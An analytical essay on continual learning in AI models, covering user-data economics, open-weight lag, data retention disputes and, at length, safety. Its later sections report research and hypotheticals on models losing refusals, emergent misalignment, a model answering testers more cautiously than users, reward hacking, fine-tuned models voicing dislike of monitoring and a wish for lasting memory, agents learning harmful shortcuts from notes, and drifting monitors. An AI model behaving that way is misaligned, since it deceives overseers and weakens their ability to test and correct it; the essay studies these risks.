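*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) showed that ordinary conversations can improve a model. It used self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher and student, on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Only the teacher saw the user's next message, which often shows what was wrong with the previous answer. The trained models followed instructions better and kept their other abilities. Because WildChat is public, a laboratory could get this benefit without having any users.

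*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found improvements from users' past conversations and from feedback in their own words. The researchers believe a deployed model would gain much more if it kept learning from its own conversations. Their experiments used a fixed set of data, so they did not test this continued learning, which Patel's loop requires.

Companies publish little about how much training on user interactions improves their models. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, reports that programmers in several programming languages accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after it trained the assistant on interactions with Microsoft employees, but gives no figures. When Cursor retrained its model on users' reactions, the number of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by just over 2%.

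Many messages also contain no lesson worth sharing. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply can imply several changes, each for different circumstances, or provide no reliable basis for a lasting change. The ban on a date library, for example, would help other customers only through the more general lesson of checking a project's rules before adding a library.

### When more data stops helping

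In 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* judged the advantage from user data to be minor compared with the savings from building and running models at scale. Companies have since begun retraining their models on user feedback several times a day, so the balance may have changed.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the flywheel. Use adds to a firm's stock of helpful data, while older data loses value because users start asking for different things. A simple equation with these features is

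$$D_{t+1} = (1-\mu)\,D_t + \eta\,Q_t$$

D is the stock of data, Q is the amount of use, η is how efficiently the firm turns use into training material, and μ is the share of the stock's value that is lost each period. If μ is 10% a month and use is steady, the stock levels off at ten months' worth of new data, so a firm can't build an ever-growing lead just by starting earlier. A rival would first have to win enough users to match the firm's level of use, but about 72% of the gap between their stocks would then disappear within a year.

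In the paper's theory, a strong flywheel leads to a single winner, and a weaker one leads to a stable group of competitors. Theory alone can't determine which outcome applies to the AI market, because that depends on how much a given amount of use improves a real model.

The value of extra users also depends on how rare the remaining lessons are. Suppose one session in 10,000 reveals a certain fault. A provider with a million sessions a day encounters it about 100 times daily, and one with 100,000 encounters it about ten times, so both can learn about it on the first day. If only one session in ten million reveals the fault, the larger provider waits about ten days to see it and the smaller one about a hundred. A large user base therefore helps most with rare problems, which may matter most to customers once models handle the common ones well.

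Economists had a similar debate about earlier digital markets. *Competing Bandits* (2020), a theoretical study of firms that learn from their users, cites Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, among those who argued that diminishing returns to data weaken the feedback loop between users and data. It objects that this reasoning considers each firm in isolation. Under competition, a firm that tries something new may briefly offer a worse service, lose users to its rival and then have less data to learn from. A small lead in data can grow in the same way until one firm has most of the market, so diminishing returns don't guarantee that smaller firms survive.

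### How quickly rivals catch up

A provider's lead would also be short if rivals could quickly copy its methods. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, notes that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later.

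The best open-weight models are still only months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts scores from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public releases, and laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier.

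Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat larger on long tasks in simulated networks.

Open models look weaker on other tests. *How far behind are open models* estimated that they trail closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, and found that the gap had grown since January 2025. One likely reason for the smaller gap on public benchmarks is that open-weight developers train on material close to those tests. Some of the gap on private benchmarks could also come from companies hosting the open models badly. The analysis also suggests, as speculation, that the gap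 in real work is larger still, partly because closed laboratories get more feedback from business customers. It is older than Raschka's comparison and doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These figures don't show the leaders building a self-reinforcing lead that rivals can't close, but learning from use may still be too small a part of their training to affect the figures. Rivals can copy a training method in a few months, whereas a provider's accumulated feedback is private. They can still recover some of that feedback's value by training on the better model's answers.

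Open-weight developers have a further disadvantage in pooled learning. When customers run a model on their own servers or through a hosting company, its developer doesn't automatically receive their feedback. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Unless Fireworks or its customers share data from that use, the developers can't learn from it.

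Pooling would also give companies more to lose by delaying a release. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned mainly from customers, a rival with a slightly worse model could have used those months to catch up.

### The price of leaving

Patel's comparison with an employee probably overstates how hard it is to switch. Unlike a new employee, a new model can train on records of its predecessor's six months in the job. If the firm has kept its corrections, the work it accepted and rejected, and some tests, the new model may need days rather than months to learn the job. It would still lack any lessons that the records don't contain.

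The provider also needs a way to move what one model has learned to another, because weights trained for one model may not work in the next. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.1 to *Covered Models*, its list of models with special data rules, on 31 August 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. If Anthropic kept a personal copy of a model for each customer, it would have to transfer what each copy had learned at every such release or leave those customers on an older model. Retraining on the customer's records would solve the problem, but a competitor with the same records could do that too. How hard it is for a customer to leave therefore depends heavily on who holds the records.

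High switching costs would also weaken the flywheel. If a firm can't easily leave its provider, a better model elsewhere won't attract it. The market could then end up with several providers, each with captive customers, instead of a single winner. Firms would have the most bargaining power before they signed up, and providers that expected high profits later would probably compete for them with low introductory prices.

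### Rewards, penalties and data retention

Some providers already reward customers for sharing data. In 2025, OpenAI offered developers free daily tokens if they shared the inputs and outputs of their requests. GitHub instead trains on the interactions of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out, and opting out doesn't remove any features. It excludes customers on its business plans. A provider with this policy learns mostly from individuals, although Patel expects the most valuable lessons to come from hard, economically important work.

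The closest recent case to Patel's penalty concerned safety monitoring. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it started storing users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company needed to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. It also says that Anthropic has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. The dispute is therefore only an analogy, but it tested whether firms would accept a restriction on their data in return for the best model.

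Many customers did not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Two days after the release of Claude Fable 5, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) described reports that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of the model while lawyers examined the policy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's new models. Less than three months after the release, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor models without retaining data.

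The headline exaggerates the change. In November, Anthropic still stored data for 30 days by default, but eligible customers could temporarily use the newest Fable models without retention while it introduced the new system. Customers have made concessions too. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a firm that normally allows no retention can switch it on for one part of its account to use the restricted models. Large customers in regulated industries got a provider to change its policy when a competitor was offering an alternative. A small firm, or any firm facing a single dominant provider, would have less influence.

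### Will Brown's case for open weights

In June 2026, Will Brown of Prime Intellect argued that firms that forbid data retention can't accept learning stored in a provider's weights. He concluded that continual learning has to run on open-weight models to be widely used. His employer would benefit if it did. In a statement published by Intel Capital, Prime Intellect describes its software as built for a future of "models that learn in production".

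The argument is plausible because training a model on data is a way of retaining that data. The trained weights can last much longer than 30 days, they may reproduce parts of the text used to train them, and nobody can reliably remove a single piece of learned information from them. A firm that won't let a provider keep its prompts for a month therefore has good reason not to let the provider train on them.

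Providers could offer managed private fine-tuning, in which they train a separate adapter for each customer and use it only for that customer. Competitors would not get what the adapter had learned, but the provider would still hold it. The provider could instead store the adapter in the customer's cloud account, as Anthropic plans to do with monitoring data, and load it only when the customer sends requests. The customer would then hold the adapter but could use it only with that provider's model.

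Some customers would drop their objections if a model that learns were useful enough, as the option to switch on retention for one workspace suggests. But firms may be less willing to allow learning that they can't undo by deleting a log.

Firms can also avoid the problem by storing notes themselves and sending the relevant ones with each request to a provider that keeps nothing. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 start-ups centred on learning from use, and predicts that saved memories and revised instructions will spread before regular weight updates. Brown's argument therefore matters most if learning in the weights works much better than good notes.

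Open weights are already a practical choice for some tasks. According to the statement published by Intel Capital, Ramp, a customer of Prime Intellect, trained a model with 35 billion weights that beat Claude Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets. This is a vendor's claim about one narrow task, and it doesn't show that the model keeps learning. Cloutier and colleagues think two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

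Firms that choose this route depend on developers to keep releasing good models. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, from June 2026, warned that this might not last. Alibaba was offering some models only as hosted services, and Moonshot required large commercial users of Kimi K2.6 to display the model's name. The essay argues that open models restrain prices even for people who never use them, because hosting companies typically charge less than a tenth of what the leading laboratories do, and customers could switch to them if the laboratories raised prices sharply.

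Companies have so far kept releasing models with open weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same week that Mistral released those of Large 4, and that the Kimi model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

But Zhang, in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, objects that downloading a model doesn't give users the means to keep improving it. The model arrives frozen, and adapting it takes expertise, computing power and clean data. Zhang runs the AI company Boltzbit and has an interest in selling an alternative, but the problem is real. A firm can keep training an open-weight model for years, but its copy may fall behind new models that the firm couldn't afford to build. The firm does keep its copy, even if the developer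 withdraws the model or changes the licence for later versions.

### Moving what a system has learned

People can move simple memories between chatbots by asking the old one to list everything it remembers about them and giving that list to the new one. Anthropic offers an import tool for Claude that works this way. The list may be incomplete, since the old chatbot might leave things out or have access to only some of the records about the user. But any capable model can read the list, and in the simulated bank, Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own.

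Trained weights don't transfer like this, because an adapter corrects one particular model. Another model's tables of weights may have different dimensions, in which case the adapter can't be added to them. Even if the dimensions match, a correction that affects how one model handles invoices could have an unrelated effect in the other, because the two models started from different random weights and learned to represent information differently.

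With an open-weight model, a firm can move the base model and the adapter together to another hosting company or to its own machines. This lets the firm leave a host that raises its prices, which customers of a closed model can't do, but it doesn't help if the firm wants to switch to a different model.

EU law helps individuals more than firms. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a common machine-readable format, and to pass it on to another company. The right applies when a computer processes the data under a contract or with the person's consent, so it should cover much of what someone has typed into a chatbot. European regulators interpret it to include data that a company observes while someone uses its service, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from that data.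 If a chatbot has inferred that a user prefers short answers, that memory may therefore fall outside the right, and a set of trained weights almost certainly falls outside it.

This right belongs to individuals, so a firm can't use it to recover what a model has learned about its business. The firm would need a contract that lets it export the assistant's notes and work records, including corrections and ratings from the firm's staff. It could use these to train a replacement from another provider, but it would have to pay for the training again.

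## Why is a model that keeps changing harder to keep safe?

The results of a safety test apply to the version of a model that the testers examined. If the model keeps learning from its users, it may behave differently a few months later. One reason is catastrophic forgetting. The weights that hold a model's safety training also hold everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite that training. A model can also learn something new that makes it less safe.

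### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative follows its hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, over six months of use. This CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It passes its safety tests before release by refusing to write malware, giving only limited help with known security flaws and writing secure code by default.

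CodeBot then works with security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss software flaws, and learns more about exploiting them than it knew when it was tested. It also starts to refuse less. When it refuses, some users explain that they need the code for security work, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns to give in, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Repeating the original tests would then not reveal the other changes.

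The CodeBot scenario is imaginary, and the Oxford essay says continual learning in leading models is probably some way off. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but CodeBot has no such step, so every change reaches its users before anyone has tested it.

Testing every version of a model becomes impractical if there are many. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Current safety tests, which include long sets of questions and sessions in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, cost far too much to repeat at that rate. A model that learned from the test sessions might also get better at passing them without becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues would avoid this by suspending learning during each test.

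Developers also use monitors to check a model's answers during use, but these can go out of date too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate them on the released version of the model. As the model changes, a monitor may raise false alarms about things the model has learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

CodeBot's refusals weaken because users object to them, but experiments have found a similar weakening after training unrelated to refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Gemma model with 2 billion on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both models became substantially less safe, although the decline was smaller than after training on harmful material.

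*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a much larger effect in models that process speech and other sounds. The researchers fine-tuned three models on harmless recordings from four datasets. This raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from below 10% to as high as 87.12%. The researchers had chosen the recordings with a similarity filter, so ordinary training data would probably do less damage.

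One explanation is that safety training is shallow. Research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse. Later training on maths problems rewards the model for starting with an answer, which could make that opening less likely.

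*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead attributes the loss to damage in a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. The audio experiments fit this account, because the models could still detect harmful requests internally after they stopped refusing them. If the account is generally true, developers might be able to restore refusals without reteaching the model what is harmful.

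Safety was difficult to restore in one experiment on models that teach themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. They checked two models with 7 billion weights each every ten training steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

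### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training can also give a model harmful habits it didn't have before. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

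The model also gave harmful answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before the training. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. So Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. A coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could be at risk of the same effect, because users sometimes accept code with flaws they haven't noticed. But all 6,000 examples in the experiment were flawed, whereas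 an assistant in everyday use would also learn from plenty of good code.

Ordinary safety tests might miss the change, because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and some could be trained to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the message. Stopping training early didn't look like an easy solution either, because the researchers found no clear point at which a model had learned the task but not the wider misbehaviour.

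Newly learned facts can have a similar effect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained a model to give false outcomes for 12 recent news events, although the model had strongly favoured the true ones. In one version, the training data contained instructions to answer falsely and never admit it. This made the model misaligned more broadly. In another version, the data described a world in which the false outcomes had happened, and the degree of misalignment was different.

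The paper argues that this matters for continual learning because a true update can look false to a model if it contradicts what the model learned earlier. That is plausible, but the version with the instruction to hide the truth is a harsh test. A firm teaching its assistant a new tax rule could explain that the rule had changed, so the assistant would not have to hide anything.

Training a model on claims about itself can change the preferences it expresses. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences that the text hadn't mentioned, including a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a desire for lasting memory. They remained cooperative on practical tasks, and the effect was smaller in two open-weight models than in GPT-4.1.

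Preparing a model in advance may not stop later training from making it misaligned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested such preparation with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, so that a model that later learned to cheat would be less likely to become misaligned in other ways. The models described cheating more favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling the models during the later training that cheating was acceptable prevented this, but a developer may not control that training once a model is learning from its users.

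### Notes can change behaviour too

An agent with frozen weights can also become less safe as its notes accumulate. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with 480 billion weights work on software bugs for three rounds and write down useful strategies. Without these notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

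The researchers also gave seven leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including which actions had earned good ratings. In one medical case, an agent whose records showed good ratings for reassurance told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of the 40 cases when they had the records, and in none when they didn't. The researchers had written the records to make a bad shortcut look successful, so these figures don't show how often the problem would arise in real use.

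In a longer simulation, an agent built up its own records over 100 rounds of customer service. It behaved well until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, which led it to associate refunds with success. Each check used only ten questions, but the result suggests that one lesson can sometimes matter more than a long period of gradual change.

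Telling the agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Corrupted lessons and the case of Tay

The customer who got the refund may simply have been pleased, but someone could deliberately try to corrupt what a model learns. This would be hard to detect if each message looked harmless and only their combined effect was dangerous. With a frozen model that keeps no notes, the effect of a manipulated conversation ends with the session, but a model that learns can carry it into later work for other people.

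The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed Tay to get better at casual conversation by talking to people. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised on 25 March and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

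Tay shows that hostile users can make a public chatbot misbehave within hours, even if its developer has tested it beforehand. It is weaker evidence about models that learn by updating their weights, because some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, and Microsoft never published a full technical account of how the system learned. Tay was also much simpler than today's language models and lacked their safety training, so we can't infer from it how quickly a modern model would learn bad behavior.

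### One shared model or many copies

Tay was a single account, so everyone who followed it saw the same failure. Pooled learning carries a similar risk, because a bad lesson that gets through testing reaches every user of the shared model. Composer, for example, learned to make invalid requests to its tools because of a flaw in Cursor's scoring, not because of any one customer. But pooling can also protect users, since one person's bad lesson is mixed with data from many others. The provider also has only one model to inspect and many users who may report a problem.

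Separate copies of a model confine a bad lesson to one person or firm, but they are harder to check. If a full set of tests takes an hour, a provider that updates one shared model every five hours needs about five hours of testing a day. A provider with 10,000 customers, each with a copy that updates daily, needs 10,000 hours of testing a day. Some customers may also refuse to let the provider see what their copies have learned.

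Keeping copies separate doesn't help much when they all have similar experiences. If users everywhere give better ratings to flattering answers, thousands of copies could learn to flatter without sharing any data. An agent's notes involve the same trade-off, because they can be kept for one user or shared among all users.

### Readable notes and limited changes

A provider can screen notes before an agent saves them, and bad notes are easier to remove later than bad lessons in the weights. Restoring an earlier version of the weights removes the bad lessons, but also any useful ones learned since then.

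People may read a note and still miss the danger in it. The coding agent's notes were strategies for fixing software, and someone looking for harmful instructions might not have found any. Agents can also copy notes more easily than weights, so a harmful set of notes could spread from one agent to another.

The size of the possible change also matters. An update is bounded if something limits how far the system can move from the version that passed its tests, and unbounded if changes can keep accumulating. In-cell learning limits how far each weight can move. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, as when GPT-6 Astra greatly improved a small model's maths by editing a tiny share of its weights. A useful limit therefore has to cover the model's behaviour as well as its weights.

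Learning during use could also make systems safer, because a model could correct a fault soon after someone reports it, without waiting for the next release. But it isn't clear that methods that work well for teaching skills will work equally well for teaching good conduct.

Readable memories would give monitors something to check besides an agent's answers and actions. They could also improve the agent's reports about itself. If someone asks why it deleted a file last month, an agent with a record of its work can look up the reason instead of guessing. This helps only if the record is accurate and the agent reports it honestly.

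Chan raises the possibility that the right solution to continual learning would also solve much of the safety problem. A method that preserved old abilities while adding new ones should also preserve a model's refusals. But it wouldn't stop the model from learning something harmful, such as the association between refunds and good ratings.

### Limiting drift

The Oxford essay suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and testing it again if it drifts too far. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which predicted forgetting fairly well in earlier experiments, can miss a dangerous change if developers average it over ordinary use.

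Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. The tested model complies with 1% of these requests, and the updated model complies with 99%. If we count only whether the model complies or refuses, the divergence on a harmful request is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5$$

If nothing else has changed, the average drift over all requests is only 0.00045. That is far less than even the gentler training method produced in the handwritten-digit example, so a limit on average drift would have to be extremely strict to detect that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Measuring drift separately on those requests would reveal the change immediately, but only for the kinds of harm the testers had thought to include.

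Researchers have tried several ways to limit this drift during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure associated with refusals. Models trained this way on maths problems kept much more of their safety and still did well at maths. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists other approaches, such as adding safety examples to the training data or moving the weights back towards safer values afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and applies methods from continual learning. These experiments used fine-tuning jobs, which are much shorter than months of learning from users.

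### Keeping logs and testing lessons first

A log of updates would help investigators work out when a model changed and which lesson caused the change. For notes, this can be as simple as keeping old versions of a file. For weights, a log can record the training data and the time of each update, but it can't fully show what the model learned. The Oxford essay proposes such logs but doesn't test them.

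A system can also test a lesson before an agent keeps it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes each lesson with a condition for when it applies and a way to check the result. The system then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks, by default 8 where it should help, 16 where it might wrongly apply and 16 that the agent could already do. The system saves the lesson only if it helps enough on the first set and does little harm on the others. The system can also narrow the condition once and try again.

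In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the tasks they were meant for, because they did too much harm elsewhere. These 101 failed on about 23% of the tasks designed to expose wrong uses, compared with about 1% for the accepted lessons. Leaving out the tests for wrong uses raised the share of saved lessons that turned out to be harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%.

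This method is promising, and much more direct than waiting for users to complain. But each lesson can require 80 attempts at tasks, because the system compares results with and without the lesson. The method also needs tasks whose results a program can check. When Tang and colleagues let a language model judge the lessons instead, the agents did worse. An assistant that advises patients or negotiates contracts would rarely have such clear tests.

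### Repeated testing and forecasts

Because testing every change to every copy isn't feasible, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting many copies learn in a simulated environment before release. Testers would pause them at intervals and record how their abilities and behaviour had changed. They could then train a monitor to predict how a copy in real use would change, and pause its learning or restore an earlier version if the predicted change looked dangerous.

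This might fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, as tiny differences in the weather can ruin a long forecast. Two copies that diverge sharply would demonstrate the problem, but testing any number of well-behaved copies couldn't rule it out. The researchers don't know how common this sensitivity is in learning systems, and recommend starting with today's agents that keep notes. They also suggest designing systems that stop learning before their behaviour becomes too hard to predict.

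Checks that use less compute could run more often. Chan suggests small classifiers that read a model's activations. These can perform about as well as language models used as monitors, with a fraction of the compute. Another option is to check that certain changes to a question don't affect the answer. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way day and night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Chan notes that researchers have yet to apply these checks to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

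### Keeping a stable part separate

Developers could also try to put a model's safety behaviour in a part that never changes and let only the rest learn. Current models don't have this separation. Freezing some of the weights wouldn't be enough, since the Cortex experiments showed that a model can lose lessons stored in frozen weights. Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost many of its refusals without any change to its weights.

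A separate program that checks the model's answers and never learns from users is easier to keep stable. Developers already use such filters, which can still block plainly harmful answers after the model changes. But they are less useful against new kinds of harm that they weren't designed to detect.

The Oxford essay expresses hope that researchers will eventually be able to check the mechanism behind refusals directly. If they knew which internal features produced refusals (50 in the essay's hypothetical), they could inspect those features after every update and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Existing methods for finding such features mostly assume the model stays fixed, and no tools can yet track the features through continual learning.

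## Do safety concerns and the law favour learning under the developer's control?

The main safety argument for keeping continual learning on a few companies' servers is that a company hosting a model can stop it from learning, whatever its users want. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can stop every copy from learning. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse and weaker for accidents, which a careful owner can also catch. The laws that apply to learning systems mostly determine who is responsible for a change, not where the model must run.

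### What a provider can do on its own servers

A model that keeps learning can drift away from the version that passed its safety tests, and hostile users can corrupt what it learns. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can record what each copy learns, test the copy and compare its results with the original version's. If something goes wrong, the provider can restore an earlier version for every user at once or pause learning. It can also check updates before they change the weights. Subramani, Arike and colleagues suggest holding back each update until a monitor has approved the answer it would reinforce.

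Control over what a model learns matters a lot when the knowledge is dangerous. Developers can remove hazardous material from a model's training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge even if someone downloads it and disables its refusals. Subramani and colleagues point out that a model that learns in use could acquire this knowledge later. A provider could try to prevent this in a model it hosts, but someone with a downloaded copy could teach it the hazardous material.

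EU lawmakers have recognised that developers differ in how much control they keep over their systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, bans companies from supplying AI systems that readily generate intimate images of real people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards. In the preamble, lawmakers wrote that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a website, could be expected to track and report misuse, and that what a developer can reasonably correct depends on how it released the system.

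But the owner of a copy can also supervise its learning. A hospital that runs its own model can test each update and keep old versions, and In-Cell Learning would let it recover the original file exactly. The provider's control matters most when the owner doesn't want supervision or doesn't know what to look for.

### Keeping the strongest learners inside the company

Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release models to the public if their learning is both unbounded and hard to inspect. They find it plausible that readable, limited updates will be enough to automate most office jobs. Harder work, such as research in mathematics or cancer, might still require unlimited changes to the weights. They think companies might keep such models mostly internal and give access only to highly trusted partners.

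Everyone else would get snapshots, which are copies of the internal model at one moment that the company tests before release. The company would release new snapshots about as often as it could test them, and each would replace the previous one. Cursor's frequent releases of Composer show that short cycles are possible, but testing for dangerous abilities would probably take longer than checking whether a coding assistant has improved.

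This forecast assumes that open-weight developers don't put pressure on companies by releasing unbounded learners. It also assumes that regulators don't push companies to narrow the gap between the models they use internally and the ones they sell. Even then, Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely the forecast is to come true. They would like more research on whether the main risks will come from internal or public use.

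OpenAI's treatment of hacking skills in 2026 is a partial precedent, because it shows that a company can hold back a dangerous ability and still sell the rest of the model. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the critical level of cyber capability. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

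The comparison fails in an important way, because OpenAI was restricting an ability it had already measured. With a continual learner, the worry is about abilities the model hasn't acquired yet, and no company can test for them all. Restricting learning would also have a higher commercial cost, because nearly all customers would benefit from a model that learns their work, while most never ask for help with advanced hacking.

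### Pressure to release anyway

Subramani and colleagues expect open-weight learners with unbounded updates to appear once continual learning is widespread. If these were much more capable than models with limited updates, commercial developers might feel they had to allow unbounded updates too. If open-weight developers copied learning methods as quickly as they have matched other advances, keeping the strongest learners inside the companies that built them would delay their wider use by months, which might still give others time to prepare.

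Competition between the leading companies also rewards early release because, as Patel says, customers can't teach a model they don't have. A company that kept its model internal could recover some of this teaching by releasing snapshots and learning from how customers used them. Its own engineers would also give the internal model plenty of difficult work.

Internal models also get less outside scrutiny. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that the Act covers general-purpose models once a company places them on the EU market, and exempts research, testing and development before then. The Act can also cover an AI system that a company uses for its own purposes, but the strictest rules apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring. A learner that helps its developer with AI research would probably avoid those rules.

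Giving trusted partners access could change this. Schnurr notes that companies already offer selected customers private previews of unreleased models. The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is still unclear how it applies to previews. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose series on the Act received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

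### Safety or commercial advantage?

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that putting a few companies in charge is also dangerous. He thinks safety depends on finding and correcting mistakes, so more researchers outside these companies need to work with the most advanced systems. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, though he accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories.

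Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed it after criticism from researchers. A provider that controls continual learning could similarly stop a model from learning a competitor's work as easily as it could block a dangerous lesson, and the customer might never find out why the model had stopped improving.

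His argument is strongest on research and oversight. It doesn't show that letting anyone download an unbounded learner would be safe, and the people running a research commons would also have to decide who gets access.

Outsiders can infer a company's motives from what it restricts. A company concerned mainly about safety should be stricter about unbounded, opaque updates than about readable notes. It would have no safety reason to stop a customer from taking a list of invoicing preferences to a competitor. It should also say publicly which test results would lead it to lift a restriction, let outsiders check the results, and apply similar limits to its own staff. If its restrictions mostly made it harder for customers to leave, and it kept its reasons secret, a commercial motive would be more likely.

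Anthropic's plan to give up control of its safety monitoring data while keeping the monitoring suggests that the safety purpose was genuine, but the company was also under commercial pressure to change its policy. Stronger evidence would be a restriction that a company kept even while losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

### Users who control what they don't understand

Today, the companies that build the most capable models also know the most about making them safe. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could separate control over models from this expertise, because users would make lasting changes that they could not test properly.

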